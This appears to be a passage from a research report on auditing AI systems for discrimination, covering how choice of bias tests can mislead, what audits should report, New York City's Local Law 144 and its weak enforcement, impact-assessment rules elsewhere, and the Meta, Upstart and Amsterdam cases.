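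When results depend this much on the test, a company can make a biased system look fair by trying several tests and reporting the most favourable. Zollo and colleagues call this "discrimination hacking" and note that it can happen unintentionally, such as when a developer keeps adjusting a test until the results look reasonable. Besides their résumé-summary experiment, they give three examples of how the choice of test can change the conclusion.

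In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful answers with hostile prompts, which companies often have another language model write. Zollo and colleagues had seven models each write 1,000 hostile questions targeting women, put them to four chatbots, and counted the offensive replies. Llama 3 8B did worst overall. But on the questions written by Mistral 7B, it looked the least discriminatory of the four, so a company using only those questions to choose a chatbot would have picked the worst one.

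The length of the conversation also affected the results. Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B swapped ranks when the hostile questions came partway through a chat, even though the earlier exchanges were at most five unrelated mathematics problems or medical questions. The size of the effect varied with the subject and with the model that wrote the hostile questions. An employer that tests its careers chatbot with single questions therefore cannot assume that the results hold later in a conversation with a candidate.

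The last example is a setting that users can change, the "guidance scale" in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. Higher values produce less novel images. Zollo and colleagues asked for pictures of white, Asian, Black and Latina women and used a classifier to score how sexualised the images were. At a setting of 3 the four groups had similar scores, but from 7 upwards the score for Latina women was far higher. A developer that tested only the lowest setting would have missed this. The experiment did not vary the settings of a text model, but it shows why an audit should cover the range that users can select.

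Repeated testing makes a false pass likely even when no one intends to deceive. Suppose a biased system has a 30% chance of passing each of five independent tests. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. A company that reports only a passing test will mislead readers about the system, even if it reports that result accurately.

The best protection is to fix the main test in advance and publish every result, including those from abandoned versions. Sometimes the plan has to change, as when Morla and colleagues realised after seeing their results that their original plan would have counted some of the same data twice. They changed it and reported four significant results under the new plan, six under the old one and three under a stricter correction. Readers can see that the number of significant results depends on the choice of analysis, and that some effect remains under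 all three.

### What an auditor should report

At a minimum, someone reading an audit needs the following:

- **Versions.** The exact model version and the dates of testing matter because, as Gao and colleagues found, the direction of bias has reversed between model generations. Some services make this difficult. For part of their data, Morla and colleagues could record only which tier of Claude they had used, not the version.
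- **Prompts and settings.** The report should reproduce everything the model received, including any company description or hiring quota, and state the settings for randomness and reasoning. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason before rating candidates, the small advantage for Black names almost disappeared.
- **Repetitions.** The auditor should give the number of profiles, names and repeated runs, along with the noise floor. Morla and colleagues recommend at least 36 profiles with three runs each for detecting a moderate effect, which they define as half the standard deviation between identical runs.
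- **Detectable effect size.** A null result should come with the smallest gap that the test would probably have found.
- **Conditions covered.** The auditor should list the jobs, answer formats, candidate orders and conversation lengths tested, and every test that they ran but left out of the main result.

For a yes-or-no test with matched pairs, an auditor can estimate the detectable gap before starting. If n is the number of independent pairs and s is the share in which only one candidate advances, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of

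2.8 × √(s/n).

With 500 pairs, of which 10% are split, the detectable gap is about 4 percentage points. If the model advances 60% of candidates overall, that gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.94, so the test would easily detect a failure of the four-fifths rule. If the model advances only 20%, the same gap means selection rates of 22% and 18% and a ratio of 0.82, so the test could only just detect such a failure. Halving the detectable gap to 2 points would take about 2,000 pairs.

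## Whether required audits and impact assessments find real harm

Several governments now require organisations to test or assess their automated systems before using them on people. Whether such a rule works depends on whether organisations do the assessments, whether the results are accurate, whether they reveal a harm, and whether anyone then changes the system. An employer can easily meet the first condition alone by publishing an audit on time that contains almost no information about its own applicants. The most closely studied rule is New York City's Local Law 144, the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

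### What Local Law 144 covers

Since July 5, 2023, employers have needed an independent audit less than a year old to use an "automated employment decision tool" for a job based in New York City. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces these requirements.

Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool needs an audit only if it produces a prediction or classification, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The employer must also rely on that output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. A language model that ranks résumés therefore needs an audit if the ranking outweighs every other criterion, but not if the recruiter gives equal weight to the ranking and a phone call. A model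 that only summarises résumés probably needs no audit, since a summary is neither a score nor a classification. Yet in Zollo and colleagues' experiment, summaries alone led to unequal interview rates. According to DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law also excludes tools that search a résumé bank or invite people to apply.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require figures for age, which is the main trait at issue in the collective action against Workday.

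For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers interview half their applicants, so this can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but 15 of the top 20 scores belong to men. The published impact ratio would be 1.00, even though the ratio for interviews would be 5/15 = 0.33 if the employer interviewed only the top 20.

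The rule sets no minimum ratio. In one of its examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, for an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer has met all the audit rule's requirements. DCWP confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

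Employers and auditors also have wide discretion over the data:

- An audit can pool records from several employers, even if they hired for different kinds of job. An employer that has used the tool before must contribute its own records, but there is no minimum amount.
- If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data. The city has defined neither statistical significance nor what makes test data acceptable.
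- Auditors may not estimate applicants' race or sex. An employer that has never collected this information may therefore end up using test data.
- The auditor can leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Test data could be informative for a language model if the auditor used matched résumés, but the rule would accept much less than that.

### Whether employers did the audits

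*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might not have heard of the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have completed an audit and kept the results private. It might also have emailed its notices to candidates, or posted its report where the students did not find it. Only some of these would be breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The law's scope also depends on how much weight an employer gives to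 the tool's output, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

Employers also have a financial reason not to look for disparate impact. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a single violation at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published impact ratio of 0.60 would help someone bring one. Employers with good results have less to lose by publishing, so the public audits probably show better results than a full set would.

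Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on a longer search for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They found more reports, but still only 44 by early November 2024, containing 116 separate audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report among them. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 successor for just 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have skipped the annual audit, stopped using the tool or moved the report.

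### Whether the audits were accurate

About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear about the source. Some of the test data could not have revealed anything about the tool. In at least one audit, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores, which would give every group roughly the same result however the real tool treats them. Another test set produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

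Real records had problems too. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

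Both limits count everyone with missing information as a member of the group. The lower limit counts them all as rejected, and the upper limit counts them all as selected.

In the city's example of a résumé screen, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), for an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants have no recorded race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 170/640 = 27% to 420/640 = 66%, depending on how many of them the tool selected, and the impact ratio could range from 0.51 to 1.27.

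All 250 are unlikely to belong to one group. A more moderate assumption is that Black applicants make up the same share of the 250 as of everyone else, or about 38 people. If the tool rejected all 38, the impact ratio would fall to 0.77, so the screen could still fail the four-fifths rule. In the published audits that disclosed enough information, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80 under the extreme assumption, and 28% under the more moderate one.

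It was also hard to tell which employers' applicants an audit covered. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had each posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and Gerchick and colleagues think these audits probably included results from the same underlying analyses. The law allows this, but an average across employers can hide a disparity at one of them, as Bommasani and colleagues found with pymetrics. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job the employer used the tool for, so a rejected applicant could not have known whether the figures applied to them.

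Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that did. These auditors had usually left out some groups when choosing the comparison group.

### Whether the audits found a harm

Two studies of the law seem to differ on how often the tools failed the four-fifths rule. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.80. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.80.

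Most of the difference between the two studies' findings comes from counting ratios in one and audits in the other. The city's example of a complete audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.80, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.96²³ ≈ 61%. Ratios within an audit are not independent, but the calculation shows that both findings can be true.

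The 53% is therefore a poor estimate of how many tools discriminate. Some of the low ratios will come from very small groups, and the law does not require a significance test or a confidence interval. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest followed no clear pattern.

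A low ratio is still a reason to investigate, but auditors seldom encouraged readers to do so. One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed" even when the vast majority of applicants had no recorded race or sex, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool in any respect. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group.

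Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter rules. But they published their data and code, and anyone can check the missing information and impossible ratios against the original reports.

### What the city did about it

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 at the same companies.

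According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 17 potential violations of the audit law concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the results properly. They were not findings that the tools discriminated. All 32 companies had already published an audit, and the city had found them through work by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows how poorly the city checked companies that had published audits, but not how many others should have published one and did not.

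The city mostly waited for complaints, and its complaint system worked poorly. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Helpline staff told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCWP's reviewers also hadn't used the agency's own workbook for investigating these cases, or the help available from the city's technology office.

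DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This carries little weight because few complaints could reach the agency and most applicants cannot know whether the law covers the software that rejected them. Its lack of resources was a more convincing defence. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new money for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

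The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix how it handles complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It would not commit to looking for violations that nobody has reported, or to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt still expect more structured enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit if employers expected it too. The firm also produced all the apparently duplicated audits that Gerchick and colleagues found.

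DCWP has since become much more active, but not noticeably under Local Law 144. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, told the council in May 2026 that it had an authorised staff of 561, the most in its history. The cases listed in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) involve delivery apps, fast-food franchises, a car dealer and others, but no hiring algorithms. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools in preparation for tougher enforcement. There appears to have been no public penalty under the law by early December.

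New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. A separate bill, introduced in May, would create an office of AI oversight within DCWP with its own complaints portal, but it is still in committee, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026).

### Impact assessments in Europe, Colorado, California and Canada

An impact assessment is broader than a bias audit. It describes what a system does, whom it might harm and how the organisation plans to prevent that harm, but it does not have to include any selection rates.

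| Rule | Who must do an assessment | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | December 2, 2027, postponed from August 2, 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Organisations using AI for important decisions, including jobs, loans and housing | Never: a 2026 law replaced the act before it took effect |
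| California's privacy regulations | Larger businesses using automated technology for decisions about jobs, housing, loans and some other services | Since January 1, 2026 for new uses; by December 31, 2027 for existing ones |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Since April 2020; the latest changes reached older systems on June 24, 2026 |

The European assessment must identify the groups a system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The organisation then notifies a regulator. A bank that scores borrowers will have to do this assessment, but an ordinary private employer will not, even though the Act classes hiring software as high-risk. Providers of such software will have separate duties, including checking their training data for bias.

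Colorado's original act would have required annual assessments of the risk of discrimination. Its replacement, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review instead, so researchers will have no required assessments from Colorado to study.

In California's assessments, businesses weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits of using their data, and may consider discrimination as one of the harms. They must start sending summary information to the state's privacy agency by April 1, 2028. The regulations won't cover many loans, because the state's privacy law exempts data covered by a federal financial-privacy law. Separate employment rules, in force since October 1, 2025, require California employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. The rules don't require an audit, but an audit would need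 those records.

Canada is the only one of the four with several years of completed assessments. A department fills in a questionnaire of roughly 100 questions, and the resulting impact score places the system at one of four levels. If the department's description of its safeguards earns at least 80% of the available points, the impact score falls by 15%. A system with a score of 55% would be at level three, where a person must make the final decision. The reduction would lower its score to about 47% (0.85 × 55%) and put it at level two, where the system can decide alone.

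The Canadian form therefore relies on a department's description of its system rather than on outcomes for applicants. The directive also requires tests for unintended bias, but the published assessments rarely contain results by group. Departments have published a few dozen assessments, while the government's first public AI register, released in November 2025, listed about 400 systems. As in New York, this gap does not prove that anyone broke the rules, because many of the listed systems make no decisions about people.

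No study, in Canada or elsewhere, seems to have compared the predictions in a set of mandatory assessments with the disparities that later appeared. The European duty and most of the Californian ones are too new to have produced enough assessments for such a study.

### What happened when someone had the data

Three other arrangements, for systems used by Meta, Upstart and Amsterdam, gave an auditor or official access to a system in use and a continuing reason to check it. Meta's system chose who saw an advertisement and the other two scored applications, so none of them involved open-ended generation.

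Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit in June 2022 over how it delivered housing advertisements. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on traits such as race and sex to decide which users saw them. Meta agreed to drop a targeting tool and build the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it and adjusts delivery while the advertisement runs. Meta estimated users' race with a version of the surname-and-address method.

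The settlement required Meta to keep the difference between the two audiences to no more than 10% by the end of 2023, for 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements when compared by sex and for 81.0% when compared by estimated race. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked Meta's figures, and a federal court could enforce the agreement, which was due to run until June 2026.

Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying real advertisements (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025). They found that it reduced the differences but made each person more expensive to reach, so a landlord with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also criticised the settlement for counting how often an advertisement appears instead of how many individuals see it, because showing the same advertisement repeatedly to the same few women would then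 count as progress.

The target also allowed a larger disparity than it appears to. If women make up half of the eligible audience but receive only 40% of the advertisement's impressions, the difference of 10 percentage points meets the target, yet women see the advertisement at 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 times the men's rate.

A 2020 report by the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, suggested that the lender Upstart charged graduates of historically Black colleges more than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart then voluntarily agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, examine its model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

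Relman Colfax compared Upstart's approval rates and prices by estimated race. It found that Upstart approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate than white applicants, but it found no comparable problem with interest rates. It then searched for less discriminatory alternatives and identified models that would have narrowed the approval gap with a small loss of measured accuracy.

Upstart and the monitor, Relman Colfax, could not agree on whether that loss was acceptable. Any estimate of a model's accuracy has a margin of error, and Relman Colfax proposed treating two models as equally accurate if the difference between them fell within it. Upstart replied that even a small loss of accuracy could matter to its business. The monitorship ended without an agreement. Relman Colfax had found a disparity in approvals and a possible remedy, but could not require Upstart to adopt it. Outside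 pressure did have some effect on a separate issue, since Upstart had changed how it used data about applicants' colleges around the time the monitoring began.

The clearest example of an organisation stopping a project because of what it measured comes from welfare in Amsterdam, rather than from hiring, lending or housing. The city built a model called Smart Check to decide which benefit applications to investigate for possible errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025. The developers chose 15 inputs, none of which was nationality or sex, and trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The first version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals. The city then reweighted the training data, which largely removed that difference in tests.

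In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The model was biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, without being better at identifying the applications that needed investigation. The city cancelled the project that November, after spending about half a million euros.

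The city could discover this because it tested the model on new applicants and compared the results with those of its existing process. The model would have passed an assessment based only on the corrected training data.

These cases suggest that good data help an auditor find a disparity, but somebody also needs the power to act on it. A court could enforce Meta's target and Amsterdam's politicians could cancel the project, while Upstart's monitor could only make recommendations. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially since all three organisations were already under public or legal pressure over discrimination.

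### Paperwork or deterrence

The evidence from New York's audit law mostly supports critics who say such mandates produce paperwork. Few employers published anything, some of those that did used data unrelated to their applicants, and the agency in charge missed most of the apparent violations in the reports it checked. No published evaluation has shown that the law narrowed a gap in hiring.

Defenders of the law can reply that it has created records that would not otherwise exist. Before 2023, an outsider who wanted impact ratios for a commercial hiring tool usually needed the vendor to volunteer them. Gerchick and colleagues had 116 sets of results to criticise only because the law required employers to publish them, and the Comptroller could check the city's work for the same reason. Even from a poor audit, a rejected applicant can learn which software the employer used, which is often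 the hardest fact to obtain before filing a lawsuit.

The law may also have deterred some employers from using these tools. According to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), some avoided them even though nobody was enforcing the law. But an employer that wants to avoid publicity may be just as likely to abandon a fair tool as a biased one, and the recruiters who replace it may be no fairer. To show that the law deters the use of biased tools in particular, researchers would need evidence that employers dropped tools with large disparities more often than tools with small ones.

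The case for audits as a way to create records is therefore stronger than the case for them as a deterrent. The case for records would be even stronger if each covered one employer and one job, reported how many people had missing information, and stayed public after the next audit.

A randomised study could separate the explanations. Local Law 144 came into force for everyone on the same day, so there is no comparison group, but a city or state introducing a new mandate could phase it in. Every employer in the study would first give a regulator confidential records of its applicants, tools and hires for a year. The regulator would then randomly choose half of the employers to begin publishing independent audits immediately, while the rest waited two years and continued to supply records.

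The possible results would look different:

- If the mandate produces only paperwork, the first group will publish more audits, but its tools and hiring rates will change no more than the second group's.
- If it deters bad tools, employers in the first group will replace or adjust the tools with the largest disparities, and their gaps in hiring will narrow.
- If it only makes employers avoid disclosure, they will give up fair and biased tools at similar rates, with no consistent improvement in hiring.

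Researchers would have to count actual hires, not just the tool's recommendations, and keep employers in the analysis after they stop using a tool. Otherwise, a company could appear to improve by moving the same decisions to an unaudited recruiter. They would also need many employers. If the standard deviation of impact ratios across employers is 0.15, a study with 200 employers in each group could reliably detect an average improvement of about 0.04 (2.8 × 0.15 × √(2/200)).

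Testing the auditors would be cheaper and not require a new law. A regulator could prepare a set of application records with a known disparity in one job, some missing demographic information and a change of model halfway through the year. It could send the same records to every firm that sells bias audits, without telling them what it had planted, and publish how many found the disparity.
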